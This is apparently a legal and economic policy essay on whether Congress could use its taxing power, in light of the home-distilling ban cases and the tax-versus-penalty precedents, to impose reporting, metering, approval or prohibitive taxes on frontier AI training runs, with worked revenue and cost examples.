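John Ream, who owns a brewpub in Ohio, wanted to distill whiskey at home and said he would register and pay the tax. In *Ream v. Department of the Treasury*, decided on April 21, Judge Raymond Kethledge of the Sixth Circuit upheld the ban on home distilling. He agreed with Jones that the Taxing Clause by itself lets Congress require only payment, but he thought the Necessary and Proper Clause gave Congress the power to impose the ban. A third judge dissented because he thought Ream had no standing to sue.

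Kethledge called the reason for the ban "almost self-evident". A still is easier to hide in a house than in a licensed distillery, and a house is harder for officials to search, both practically and legally. He also thought Congress could consider more than the home distillers who would pay the tax. For each one who paid, many others would not, and some of the people who drank their untaxed whiskey would otherwise buy taxed whiskey from a store.

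Suppose that without the ban, hobbyists would make 1,000 gallons, owe $13.50 in tax on each, and pay it on only 100. The ban would cost the government $1,350 in lost tax. But if it led drinkers to replace 300 of the 1,000 gallons with taxed spirits from a store, the government would collect $4,050, a net gain of $2,700.

Kethledge answered the problem of limits by saying that his decision depended on its facts. Americans had evaded liquor taxes since the founding, and Congress had heard a month of testimony about the evasion. He did not think Congress could tax bread and then ban home baking on the theory that home bakers might not pay the tax.

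Kethledge has the better argument about revenue. A rule can stop some taxpayers from paying and still raise more money overall, and Jones did not really explain why Congress may not consider the overall gain. But the evidence that home stills were a large part of the problem is weaker than Kethledge made it sound. Ream (2026), in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, notes that the 280-page House report mostly describes large commercial distillers who found bribing officials cheaper than paying the tax. Two inspectors told the committee that they never found an illegal still hidden in a house. The government cites another witness, who described a still in a cellar, and an 1866 Treasury report of "great numbers of small stills" in city attics and cellars.

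The government also argues that Jones's reasoning would invalidate registration, because a distiller who refuses to register can't legally distill either. This argument is only partly convincing, because anyone can register by following the rules, but no homeowner could get his house approved as a distillery. When the plaintiffs' lawyer asked about permits in 2023, the agency would not consider an application.

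### The question before the Supreme Court

The full Fifth Circuit refused to rehear *McNutt* in June. On October 19, the Supreme Court agreed to review the case and put Ream's petition on hold, Townhall's *The Supreme Court Will Review Reconstruction-Era Ban on Home Distilleries* (2026) reported. In early November, Legal 500's *Supreme Court To Review Constitutionality Of Federal Home-Distilling Ban* (2026) expected oral argument in early 2027 and a decision by early July.

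The question presented is whether the ban is necessary and proper for carrying out Congress's power to tax. The government is not defending it under the Commerce Clause. According to the Congressional Research Service, the trial judge in *McNutt* rejected a commerce argument, partly because he did not think Congress had regulated the interstate liquor market comprehensively. The government dropped the argument on appeal. In *Ream*, it made the argument in the lower courts, citing the homegrown marijuana case, *Raich*, but later abandoned it. Ream wanted the Supreme Court to overrule *Raich*, and the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) urged the Court not to take up that question.

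The decision will therefore probably have little bearing on what Congress can require of commercial AI developers under its commerce power. It will matter most for people who train models without selling them, and for any statute that a court treats as relying on the taxing power alone.

### Reports and meters

A report on each training run would resemble an ordinary tax return. It would state who trained the model, where and when, and how many operations the run used. The tax authorities could also ask for the number of parameters and training tokens, to roughly check the developer's count of operations. Jones and Kethledge would very likely accept these requirements. They would be less likely to accept a duty to report whether the model can help someone build a weapon, since the answer does not affect the tax.

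Congress would probably also want reports on runs somewhat below the taxed size. Without them, a developer could split one large run into several smaller ones, or claim that a run had stopped just short of the threshold. A developer might use Jones's reasoning to object that Congress was regulating people who owed no tax. The single schedule with a low initial rate would weaken that objection, because smaller runs would also owe some tax.

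Meters that count the operations chips perform would closely resemble the locks and seals on distilling equipment. Jones approved of rules that help officials measure a taxed product. She cited *Felsenheld v. United States* (1902), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban coupons and prizes from packages of taxed tobacco so that each package contained only what the government had taxed. The government cites the same case to argue more broadly that Congress may make any rule about producing taxed goods that is "not in itself unreasonable".

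Chips used for training also run finished models and do other work that the tax would not cover, so a cloud company could compare a meter on all its chips to the ban in *Dewitt*, which restricted one product to protect a tax on another. But a meter would not prohibit any sales, and without one officials might not know which chips the company had used for training. The government could also cite McNutt, who needed a federal permit for his fuel still even though he was not making liquor with it. Nobody in the case objected to that requirement.

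Jones's suggestion of taxing capacity would avoid the need to count operations. For AI, Congress could define capacity as the number of chips multiplied by their top speed and by the time they were available. But this would overstate the amount of training. If a company trained for a month at 40 percent of its chips' top speed and used 10^26 FLOP, its capacity would be 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Congress could correct for this with a lower rate, but a data center used only to answer chatbot questions would still owe as much as one with the same capacity used to train a new model.

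### Approval before a run starts

Congress could require a developer to get approval from the tax authorities before starting a large training run. Approval could depend on whether the developer had registered, installed working meters, agreed to inspections and shown that it could pay. Jones would probably treat the approval as a license if officials had to approve every developer who met the conditions. Kethledge would ask whether the conditions were a reasonable way to secure the tax, and they seem to be.

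Both judges would probably object if officials could refuse a training run because they thought the model would be dangerous. The developer could not train even if it paid the tax in full, and Jones disliked the distilling ban for the same reason. Kethledge upheld the ban partly because he thought its real purpose was to collect revenue, and a safety veto would have a different purpose. Congress would need its commerce power, or perhaps its defense powers, to support such a veto.

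Requiring proof of ability to pay could also become an obstacle. If a training run would owe $3 billion and the developer had to deposit the full amount first, few companies could start. A later payment date would be easier to defend. The 1868 act required distillers to pay before spirits left the warehouse, and Congress could similarly require a developer to pay before releasing or selling the model. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fifth and Sixth Circuits Divided on Whether the Necessary and Proper Clause* (2026), the government also has a first claim on distilled spirits until someone pays the tax. A similar claim on a model would give the developer a reason to pay, though the claim would be worth less if the developer had already published the model.

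### Training only in listed facilities

A rule allowing large training runs only in listed data centers would use much the same method as the distilling ban. How a facility gets on the list would matter. A list open to any site with meters and access for inspectors would work like a license, and Jones might accept it. If officials chose ten sites and closed the list, a developer elsewhere would, like McNutt, have no way to qualify. The government told the Fifth Circuit that the distilling ban only controlled where people put their stills, but Jones did not accept that description.

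Even Kethledge's reasoning might not justify a closed list. He relied on a long history of evasion, and a new training tax would have none. The Congressional Research Service considers it unclear whether his approach would support similar rules outside alcohol. AI training is also harder to hide in a house than distilling is. A still can produce a taxable gallon at home, but a single H100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed would need more than 8,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Hidden or scattered data centers are a more realistic concern, and Congress would do well to collect evidence of them before restricting where developers may train.

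A prohibitive rate creates a further problem. Kethledge reasoned that drinkers who could not get untaxed whiskey would buy taxed whiskey, so the government would gain revenue. But if the tax on training in a listed data center were more than a developer could earn from the run, closing its hidden data center would make it give up the run. The rule would prevent evasion without raising revenue. The government could still say that the rule protected revenue from smaller runs taxed at the low rate, or that it made sure nobody trained without paying. Its argument would be much stronger for a moderate tax that developers were expected to pay.

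### What the ruling could change

The Court could uphold or strike down the distilling ban on any of several grounds, and its reasoning would matter more to a training tax than the result.

| Ruling on the distilling ban | Reports and meters | Approval before a run | Listed facilities only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld because Congress has wide latitude over taxed activities | Valid | Valid if it helps collect the tax | Probably valid if evasion is a plausible risk |
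| Upheld because of the history of liquor tax evasion | Probably valid | Probably valid if open to all who qualify | Doubtful without evidence of evasion |
| Struck down because it stops a taxed activity | Valid | Valid only if open to all who qualify | Invalid unless any suitable site can join |
| Struck down because it applies before any tax is due | Reports after a run valid; meters doubtful | Probably invalid | Probably invalid |

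The last ruling would do the most damage, because officials would have to rely mainly on records and inspections after training had begun, when a developer might already have a finished model. The government read the trial judge's opinion in *McNutt* as taking this view, and warned that it would also invalidate permits for ordinary distillers. Jones avoided that result by accepting permits, so the Supreme Court is unlikely to go so far.

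Even if the Court ruled as broadly as possible for the government, Congress could not attach whatever rules it liked to the tax, because the Court's objections to the child labor tax in *Drexel* would still apply. Congress should therefore give the inspections to the tax authorities and have them check chips and meters instead of judging whether a model is safe.

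## How high would a tax have to be to stop frontier training?

To stop frontier training, a tax would probably have to cost a developer tens of billions of dollars per run, more than a hundred times what the computation itself costs. No tax now before Congress is nearly that high. Lawmakers proposed several AI taxes in 2026, but these were meant to raise money, protect jobs or charge data centers for the strain they put on their neighbors.

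### The taxes before Congress

The largest proposed tax is in Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a Senate bill that would put an excise on "systemically important AI activity". It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, computing equipment, AI services or advanced robotics. Each company would pay in newly issued shares until the Treasury owned half of it. A company with a billion shares would have to issue a billion more, and it would owe another share for each one it later gave its employees or sold to investors. A public fund would hold the shares and pay out about 5 percent of its value each year. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel 2026) cites estimates that the fund would start at around $7 trillion and pay each American about $1,000 in the first year.

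Sanders uses training compute to help decide who owes the tax, because selling or developing a model trained with at least 10^25 operations counts as an AI service. But the amount owed doesn't depend on how much a company trains. The tax would halve the existing owners' share of the profit from a new training run, but a profitable run would remain profitable. The government could slow training through a new commission, which would vote the fund's shares and place directors on company boards, with public safety as one of its goals.

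Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), H.R. 10044 in the House, would charge companies that develop or sell large AI models either 2 percent of the market value of the tokens their models process or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services and some dealings with affiliates, whichever is higher. Those rates would rise when unemployment is above 5 percent, according to PRIA's bill summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. A company with $10 billion in AI revenue would owe $300 million, unless its tokens were worth more than $15 billion, which could happen if it gave many of them away. The money would pay for public jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care.

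In *Why We Need to Tax AI*, Senator Warren (2026) called for a "reasonable excise tax" on the energy that data centers use, but did not name a rate. She wants to spend the money on health care, education and a jobs guarantee. Representative Andrea Salinas has introduced a similar tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centers above one megawatt. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

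Senator Ron Wyden's plan, set out in the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), would take a "low single-digit" percentage of data center operators' gross receipts and end several tax breaks for new data centers. Wyden wants to use the money mainly to help people harmed by AI's effects on the economy. Because a company that trains models in its own data center receives no payment for doing so, the staff would assign the largest operators a minimum level of receipts based on their costs plus a profit margin. The staff also promise that the plan "will not end data center development".

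### Proposals that do aim to slow training

Casar has come closest to wanting a slower industry. A few months before his bill, his op-ed *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026) suggested measuring the computing power used to train and run models as well as their tokens. If the tax slowed the adoption of AI by big companies, he wrote, that would be "a feature as much as a bug". But he wanted to give workers time to adapt, not to keep dangerous models from being built.

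*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026) includes taxes on data center water use, chips, tokens and robotaxis, but none of its 34 headings is a tax on training compute. Researchers have begun to discuss the reason for such a tax, though. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen 2026) counts the systemic risks of rapid frontier development among the costs that AI companies can shift onto other people.

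The proposals meant to slow training come mostly from blogs and online forums. Sammet and Wale wrote one for a hackathon not long after GPT-4 came out. They would tax the product of a model's parameter count and the amount of data used to train it. That is close to a compute tax, because engineers estimate training compute from the same two quantities. In their example, the tax on a model the size of GPT-3 would be $1 billion, about 200 times what it cost to train. GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the tax comes to more than $3,000 per 10^18 FLOP. At that rate, the tax on a run of 10^26 FLOP would be over $300 billion, and it is hard to imagine anyone paying that.

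Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, would also tax training runs, with the tax rising faster than the size of the run. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the compute that AI companies use for internal research, a progressive tax below that cap to encourage them to economize, and a separate cap on individual training runs. It relies on the caps, not the tax, to stop training.

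### Taxing chips or taxing computation

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood distinguish two kinds of compute tax in a 2026 Brookings paper, *The Future of Tax Policy*. As Albrecht (2026) describes them in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Congress could tax either the stock of chips and data centers or the flow of what they produce, such as tokens and images. Korinek and Lockwood are more sympathetic to taxing the flow, with an exemption for AI services that one business sells to another. Albrecht, an economist who opposes both taxes, thinks the exemption would turn the tax on the flow into an ordinary sales tax on consumer AI.

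A tax on training operations would be a tax on a flow, since a company would owe nothing for idle chips. But it would also affect investment, much as a tax on building factories would, because training produces a model that the company will use for months or years.

A tax on chips, like the tax on capacity discussed earlier, would be the same whether or not a company was training. At $10,000 a year per chip, a company with 100,000 chips would owe $1 billion. That would give it a reason to buy fewer chips, but it could train as much as it liked on the chips it had without owing more. If Congress taxed training operations instead, the company could rent out its chips without owing anything and would pay only when it trained.

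### What critics of a compute tax assume

Albrecht's main objection is that computation is an input to other products, including new drugs, weather forecasts and fraud detection. He relies on a standard result by economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that governments should tax what people finally buy and leave inputs untaxed. Taxing inputs makes companies produce less efficiently, which leaves less to share out. He adds that data centers are capital, and that workers bear much of a tax on capital because companies invest less, which lowers wages. Michel (2026) makes both arguments for Cato in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*.

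Others emphasize lost growth. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from ITIF, a think tank that promotes technological innovation, notes that official forecasters expect US productivity to grow only 1.4 percent a year until 2035, compared with more than 3 percent in many years of the 1960s. ITIF expects AI to help close that gap and a compute tax to make that harder. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* also warns of slower innovation.

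All of these arguments depend on slower AI progress being a drawback. They are strong against a compute tax that funds job programs, because Congress could raise the money in less harmful ways, but much weaker against a tax meant to stop dangerous training, whose supporters have already decided that stopping it is worth the lost growth. Albrecht more or less concedes this when he says a compute tax may be sensible for someone who simply wants less AI.

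Economists also have a standard rule for taxing harmful activities, named after Arthur Pigou, which sets the tax equal to the harm done to other people. If a training run of 10^26 FLOP had one chance in a thousand of causing $10 trillion in damage, its expected harm would be $10 billion, which would justify a tax of $100 per 10^18 FLOP. Albrecht is wary of such reasoning because nobody knows the real probability, and thinks the benefits AI companies create for others might even justify a subsidy.

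A flat rate per operation would also match the risk poorly, because it would charge the first company to train a more powerful model the same as a company that later trains a similar one. A commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal pointed out that the first company adds far more risk, whereas every driver who burns a gallon of gasoline does about the same harm.

The revenue from a tax meant to stop training doesn't matter, though some critics argue that it would be too small. Michel cites a forecast of $1.4 trillion in AI spending next year and calculates that even a 100 percent tax on it would not cover the federal deficit. *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (Choi and Connell, 2026) finds that a fixed AI tax does serious economic damage if lawmakers guess wrong about whether AI will replace workers or help them, but this doesn't matter for a tax meant to stop training either.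 The paper proposes taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidizing it when real wages rise. Applied to training, that rule could have the government subsidize frontier runs when real wages rise.

The practical objections are harder to dismiss. Albrecht doubts that Congress can define taxable computation without either letting companies escape the tax by relabeling what they do or taxing everything with a processor. A tax limited to very large training runs would spare ordinary devices, but companies could still relabel their work. ITIF and Michel also expect developers to move abroad, which is a problem for a ban as well.

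### What a run costs, with and without the tax

An Nvidia H100 at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. Rental prices vary, and newer chips do more work per hour. The computation would cost $140 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, or $280 million at $4. Neither figure includes staff, data or failed experiments.

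At the lower price, the developer pays about $1.40 for every 10^18 FLOP. A tax of $1 on the same amount would add $100 million to the run, and a tax of $100 would add $10 billion. The energy and data center taxes proposed in Congress would add far less:

| Tax | Added to a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Salinas: 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | About $1 million |
| Wyden: receipts tax, if the rate were 3 percent | About $4 million |
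| $1 per 10^18 FLOP | $100 million |
| $100 per 10^18 FLOP | $10 billion |

The first row assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, and the second applies the tax to the $140 million cost of the computation. The Sanders tax would add nothing to the cost of a particular run, and the Casar tax would mostly apply later, when the developer sold access to the model.

The leading developers could easily afford the $100 million. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Reuters, citing a single source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. If these figures are right, $100 million is about half a day's revenue for either company, and $10 billion is seven or eight weeks' revenue.

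Even a $10 billion tax might not stop frontier training. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is profitable, according to Ramzanali, so they would probably have to raise the money from investors, who have been willing to fund very large losses. The biggest technology companies also have other income. The Finance Committee staff put this year's data center spending by the largest cloud companies at roughly $700 billion, or 70 times the tax.

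A developer would compare the large model with the best one it could train without owing much tax. Suppose it expects $40 billion in pre-tax profit from the large model and $15 billion from the smaller one. To stop it from training the large model, the tax would have to exceed the $25 billion difference, so in this example Congress would need a rate above $250 per 10^18 FLOP.

Congress can't observe what a developer expects to earn from a training run, so it would have to guess, and guess high to be sure of stopping the run. A cautious choice would be a tax equal to a full year's revenue at the largest developer. That is $70 billion on the Axios figure, or $700 per 10^18 FLOP for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which is about 500 times the cost of the computation. If frontier runs were ten times as large, a rate of $70 per 10^18 FLOP would produce the same bill.

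### How revenue falls as the tax works

Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, argue that Congress can't expect an AI tax both to raise a lot of money and to slow AI very much, because a tax that sharply reduces an activity leaves little to tax. Avi-Yonah (2025), a tax law professor who wants to use taxes to regulate AI, goes further in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* and says that "the ideal regulatory tax raises zero revenue".

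A simple example shows the pattern. Suppose companies would carry out 20 frontier training runs a year without a tax, and that every $1 billion of tax per run stops two of them. If the tax is *t* billion dollars, there are 20 − 2*t* runs, and revenue in billions is:

revenue = *t* × (20 − 2*t*)

| Tax per run | Runs that go ahead | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | $0 |
| $1 billion | 18 | $18 billion |
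| $5 billion | 10 | $50 billion |
| $9 billion | 2 | $18 billion |
| $10 billion | 0 | $0 |

Revenue is highest when the tax stops ten of the twenty runs. A Congress that came to depend on the money would be tempted to leave the rate there and let the other ten continue. A revenue forecast alone is also weak evidence of whether a tax will work, because a $1 billion tax that stops two runs raises $18 billion, the same as a $9 billion tax that stops eighteen. The example doesn't address whether a court would accept a rate near the bottom of the table.

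Real developers are unlikely to drop out so evenly. If two of the 20 runs were worth $50 billion each to their developers, a $10 billion tax would stop the other 18 and raise $20 billion. Raising the tax to $49 billion would stop neither remaining run and would raise $98 billion. The last developer still training might also have the most to gain, because it would have the only new frontier model on the market. To stop all frontier training, Congress would have to set the tax higher than the most valuable run is worth to its developer.

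### How a fixed tax would lose its effect

Even a well-chosen rate would not stay right for long, though cheaper chips would be a minor problem if the rate were high. If the price of computation fell by half, the $140 million run would cost $70 million, but that saving would be small next to a $10 billion tax bill. But at a rate of $1 per 10^18 FLOP, the total cost including tax would fall from $240 million to $170 million. A tax set as a percentage of the cost of computation would be worse, because the tax would also fall by half.

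Revenue growth could do more to weaken a tax fixed in dollars. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualized revenue in 2025 at a little over $20 billion, according to Sherwood News, so a $10 billion tax would have taken almost half of it. Based on the Axios figure, the same tax would now take about a seventh of annualized revenue.

Better training methods would let developers avoid the tax without giving up much ability in their models. As Gordon and Patel note, the base of a compute tax shrinks as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, the tax on training a model at that level would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion after one year and $1.25 billion after three. Congress would have to double the rate each year to keep the tax the same.

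A threshold would fail faster. If the high rate began at 10^26 FLOP, a model that now needs 2 × 10^26 FLOP would fall below that after a year of improvements in training. Sanders's wealth fund bill requires the Treasury to adjust its threshold of 10^25 operations every year to account for such improvements. Officials would have to measure them, though, and developers keep many of their methods secret.

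This is also a reason to be careful with Mowshowitz's steeply rising tax. Sammet and Wale considered a model that would owe $1 trillion until someone discovered how to get the same abilities with half the parameters. The developer would still owe $500 billion under their proportional tax, but the bill might shrink by a factor of a million under a tax that rose very steeply with size.

Developers could also split up their runs. Suppose Congress used the two-rate schedule described earlier, which would charge only $10 million on the first 10^26 FLOP, and set the higher rate at $100 per 10^18 FLOP. A developer would then owe $10.01 billion on a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but only $20 million if it passed the run off as two separate runs of 10^26 FLOP.

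The obvious answer is to count all the training a model has ever received, including the training of earlier versions. Sammet and Wale would do this by treating a model as new only if its parameters started out random or all the same. That would catch a developer who paused a run and renamed the model. It might not catch one who trained several smaller models separately and had them work together, as another commenter suggested. It is unclear how well combining smaller models would work for the most capable systems, but a tax of several billion dollars would give companies a good reason to try it.

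Developers can also move computation from training to use. They now improve models partly by having them attempt problems and then training them on the best attempts. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If a developer generates ten attempts of equal length and trains on one, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for every 6 in training. A tax that counted only the training step would miss about 77 percent of the computation. Congress could count the generation of training material as training, but officials would then have to determine which of a model's outputs the developer later used for training.

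Finally, a developer could train a smaller model and have it use more computation to answer each question. This would make up for some of the ability lost in training, and a training tax would not apply to the extra computation. Congress could tax that computation too, but hospitals, banks and other ordinary users would then share the cost, the outcome Albrecht and the other critics warn about.

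## At what point would a training tax count as a prohibition?

No court has named a rate at which a federal tax becomes a prohibition. The margarine and firearms cases suggest there may be no such rate, but *NFIB*, the 2012 decision on health insurance, suggests there is one and does not specify it. A training tax that most developers could sensibly pay would almost certainly be valid. A court might strike down a tax that almost none of them would pay. If the law imposed a huge charge on developers who trained without an agency's approval, a court would probably treat the charge as a penalty.

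The answer matters most for people who train models without selling them, because the government could probably defend a tax on commercial training under the Commerce Clause even if a court considered it a penalty. It would also matter for companies if a judge looked only at the power Congress had used, as Judge Hendrix did in the silencer case.

### Three drafts

Suppose Congress sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and is choosing between three drafts:

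- a moderate tax of $10 for every 10^18 FLOP above the threshold
- a steep tax of $300 for every 10^18 FLOP above the threshold
- an approval tax of $20 billion on any run that passes the threshold without the approval of a federal safety agency

The IRS would collect the moderate and steep taxes regardless of what the developer knew or intended. Under the approval tax, the safety agency's inspectors would look for unapproved runs, and a developer would owe nothing if it did not know its run had passed the threshold.

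| Size of run | Moderate tax | Steep tax | Approval tax, if not approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP | $10 million | $300 million | $20 billion |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $1 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| 10^27 FLOP | $9 billion | $270 billion | $20 billion |

Developers would compare these amounts with what they could gain by crossing the threshold. Suppose they plan 20 runs of 2 × 10^26 FLOP each next year. Four of the runs would each bring in $500 million more in pre-tax profit than the best model the developer could train below the threshold. Fourteen would each bring in $5 billion more, and two would each bring in $50 billion more.

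The moderate tax would stop the four least valuable runs and raise $16 billion from the other sixteen. The steep tax would stop eighteen and raise $60 billion from the remaining two. If the agency approved nothing, the approval tax would also stop eighteen runs, and it would raise $40 billion. If the agency approved everything, the tax would stop nothing and raise nothing. (Developers could also shrink their runs to owe less, which this example ignores.)

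### How the drafts compare with the insurance payment

For the fourteen developers in the middle, the moderate tax would take a fifth of the extra profit. That is close to the lower of Roberts's two examples, in which the insurance payment was about 15 percent of the price of a policy. The steep tax would take six times the extra profit, leaving a developer that paid it $25 billion worse off than if it had trained the smaller model. The approval tax would leave it $15 billion worse off.

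The approval tax also wouldn't increase with the size of the training run. Taft objected that a company owed the child labor tax in full whether it employed one child or 500. Similarly, a developer barely over the threshold would owe as much as one with a run ten times larger. The steep tax is better in this respect because, like the margarine tax, it charges a set amount per unit, however high.

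Congress could fix some of the approval tax's problems by charging per FLOP, ending the exemption for developers who acted unknowingly, and leaving inspections to the IRS. But developers would still owe the tax for acting without permission, much as grain traders in *Hill* owed tax for trading outside approved exchanges. Unless Congress had some other power to regulate the training, courts would probably strike down the tax.

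| | Moderate tax | Steep tax | Approval tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax as a share of a $5 billion gain | 20% | 600% | 400% |
| Depends on what the developer knew? | No | No | Yes |
| Who enforces it | IRS | IRS | IRS and safety agency |
| Grows with the run? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Runs stopped, out of 20 | 4 | 18 | 0 to 18, depending on approvals |
| Revenue | $16 billion | $60 billion | $0 to $40 billion |
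| Sensible choices for most developers | Pay or stay below the threshold | Stay below the threshold | Get approval or stay below the threshold |
| Likely ruling under the taxing power alone | Valid | Uncertain | Penalty |

### A test based on effects

In *Not the Power to Destroy*, law professors Cooter and Siegel (2012) propose a test for uncertain cases. They argue that a charge is a tax if it reduces an activity and a penalty if it prevents the activity. They posted a draft five months before the *NFIB* decision, in which Roberts reasoned similarly but did not cite them.

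They first describe two extremes. A pure penalty condemns what a person did. It costs more than people usually gain from the conduct, and it rises if they act intentionally or do it again, so almost everyone avoids the conduct and the government collects little. A pure tax permits the conduct, costs less than many people gain from it, and does not rise with intent or repetition. Some people cut back, but many carry on and pay, which raises revenue.

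Many charges are a mixture of the two. A city may call its charge for overstaying at a parking meter a "fine", but plenty of drivers decide that the extra time is worth the money. Speeding fines are different because they rise with repeated offenses, until the driver loses his license. Cooter and Siegel would classify mixed charges by their effect, which usually depends on the amount rather than the wording:

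| | Law condemns the conduct | Law permits the conduct |
|---|---|---|
| High charge | Pure penalty | Penalty in effect |
| Low charge | Tax in effect | Pure tax |

They predict the effect by asking whether the charge exceeds what almost everyone would gain from the conduct, whether it depends on the person's state of mind, and whether it rises with repetition. The charge is almost certainly a penalty if all three answers are yes, and almost certainly a tax if all three are no. If the answers are mixed, a court needs direct evidence of how people will behave, and the amount of the charge will usually matter most.

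The moderate training tax meets none of the three criteria for a penalty, which are amount, state of mind and repetition. The approval tax meets the first two and would stop nearly all unapproved training, so it is a penalty. The steep tax permits training and ignores intent and repetition, but it exceeds the value of eighteen of the twenty runs. If that counts as deterring "almost everyone", the steep tax would be a penalty in effect. Cooter and Siegel say that 98 percent would count and 51 percent would not, and they leave the courts to decide where the line falls. Eighteen out of twenty is 90 percent, which seems closer to prevention.

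They count as "everyone" only people who pay the charge or change their behavior because of it. If the tax applied only above 10^26 FLOP, that group would be the developers of the twenty large runs. If Congress also put a small tax on smaller runs, as in the single schedule suggested earlier, the group would include many developers who paid and kept training. The government could then argue that the tax reduced AI training in general rather than preventing it. A skeptical judge might reply that stopping every large run prevents a distinct activity, much as a ban on trucks would do more than reduce driving.

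The third question affects how Congress should deal with developers who split up their training runs. Counting all the training a model has received should be safe, because the tax would still depend on the amount of computation. Charging a developer a higher rate for its second large run would be riskier, because it would resemble a harsher penalty for a repeat offender.

Cooter and Siegel think expected harm helps Congress choose between a tax and a penalty, but they classify a charge that prevents the conduct as a penalty even if it exactly matches the harm. Arguing that $30 billion is a fair estimate of the harm expected from a run would therefore not affect how they classify the steep tax.

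### What revenue estimates could prove

Under this theory, judges would ask whether Congress could rationally have expected the charge to reduce the conduct without preventing it, rather than forecast developers' responses themselves. They would give Congress the benefit of the doubt in close cases. Cooter and Siegel treat the official forecasts for the insurance payment, which projected $54 billion in revenue from 2015 to 2022, as strong evidence that it was a tax.

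A forecast of $16 billion from sixteen developers would help the moderate tax in the same way. The steep tax is a harder case because it would stop more runs and still raise more money. Cooter and Siegel generally expect a charge that prevents conduct to raise little revenue, but that need not hold in an industry where one or two companies might pay $30 billion each. They say that a charge can be too coercive to be a tax even if a few people with unusual resources still pay it. Some judges might still find it odd to call a charge that raises $60 billion a penalty.

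Uncertainty could also make a revenue forecast misleading. If there were a 10 percent chance that one developer would pay $30 billion and a 90 percent chance that nobody would pay, the forecast would average out to $3 billion. That looks like a tax that raises substantial revenue, but it would most likely raise nothing. A court should therefore ask how many developers the forecasters expected to pay, as well as how much revenue they expected.

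The industry's rapid growth would help the government argue that the tax is not a prohibition. If the reported figures are right, OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 was less than the steep tax on one training run, but by September 2026 it was more than twice that tax. Congress could rationally expect some developers to be able to afford the tax within a few years, even if none could now. Cooter and Siegel do not settle whether a court should judge a charge by the effects expected when Congress passed it or by those expected when someone sues. Using the later date would help the government if the tax had become easier to pay. But the government could hardly argue that developers would soon be able to pay if Congress planned to raise the rate every year to keep the tax unaffordable.

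### Why the steep tax might stand

Lower courts have to follow a Supreme Court precedent that directly applies, even if later decisions have weakened its reasoning. *NFIB* did not overrule *McCray*, the margarine case, and the government would argue that *McCray* directly applies to a high tax on each operation.

The government could also cite *Sonzinsky*, the firearms case, against any test that depends on how strongly a tax deters people. Cooter and Siegel acknowledge that the cases contradict one another and don't claim to reconcile them all. Their theory fits *NFIB* well but would be hard to apply without limiting *McCray* and the marijuana case, *Sanchez*.

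Motive should not hurt the steep tax, since it did not hurt the insurance payment. Cushman also points out that Roberts and the dissenters both defined a penalty as punishment for an unlawful act. The steep tax makes nothing unlawful, so on that definition it is a tax. (Cushman himself thinks the definition is too narrow.)

The government would also point out that the Court has rarely struck down a federal tax as a penalty. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Taxing Power* (2024) finds only a few such cases, from the 1920s and 1930s. In one of them, *United States v. Butler* (1936), the Court objected to a tax that funded farm subsidies because Congress was using the money to control farm production, not because the tax was too high.

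The government was collecting no tax in the later cases it lost on machine guns, the zero-dollar insurance mandate and silencers, so those rulings did not rest on a tax being too high. *Kurth Ranch* did involve a very high tax, but it was a state tax.

This record is less reassuring than it looks, because the courts had few chances to find a tax too high. When the commerce power covered almost anything Congress might want to tax heavily, challengers had little to gain by arguing that a tax was really a penalty.

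The tax code also contains charges that hardly anyone would choose to pay. Since 1969, Congress has taxed "self-dealing" between insiders and private foundations, which are charities that usually get their money from one family or company. Under the *Internal Revenue Code*, a founder who sold his foundation a building for $1 million would owe 10 percent, or $100,000, for each year or part of a year until he undid the sale or the tax authorities acted. If he had not undone it by then, he would owe another 200 percent, or $2 million. A foundation manager who took part would owe a smaller tax, but only if he knew that the sale was self-dealing. Congress has therefore used the word "tax" both for a charge that depends on knowledge and for one meant to be unbearable.

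Cooter and Siegel call these foundation taxes mislabeled penalties and note that they raise negligible revenue. That supports the government's claim that Congress can use the tax code to stop conduct, but Congress's long use of a tax does not establish, as a court ruling would, that the taxing power alone supports it. The government could also defend the foundation taxes as a way to prevent abuse of the foundations' income tax exemption, but that defense would not cover a tax on most AI developers, which receive no such exemption. A founder can also avoid the 200 percent tax by reversing the deal. Congress could similarly impose the steep tax only on developers that refused to delete their models, but that would look even more like punishment for disobedience.

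### Why it might fall

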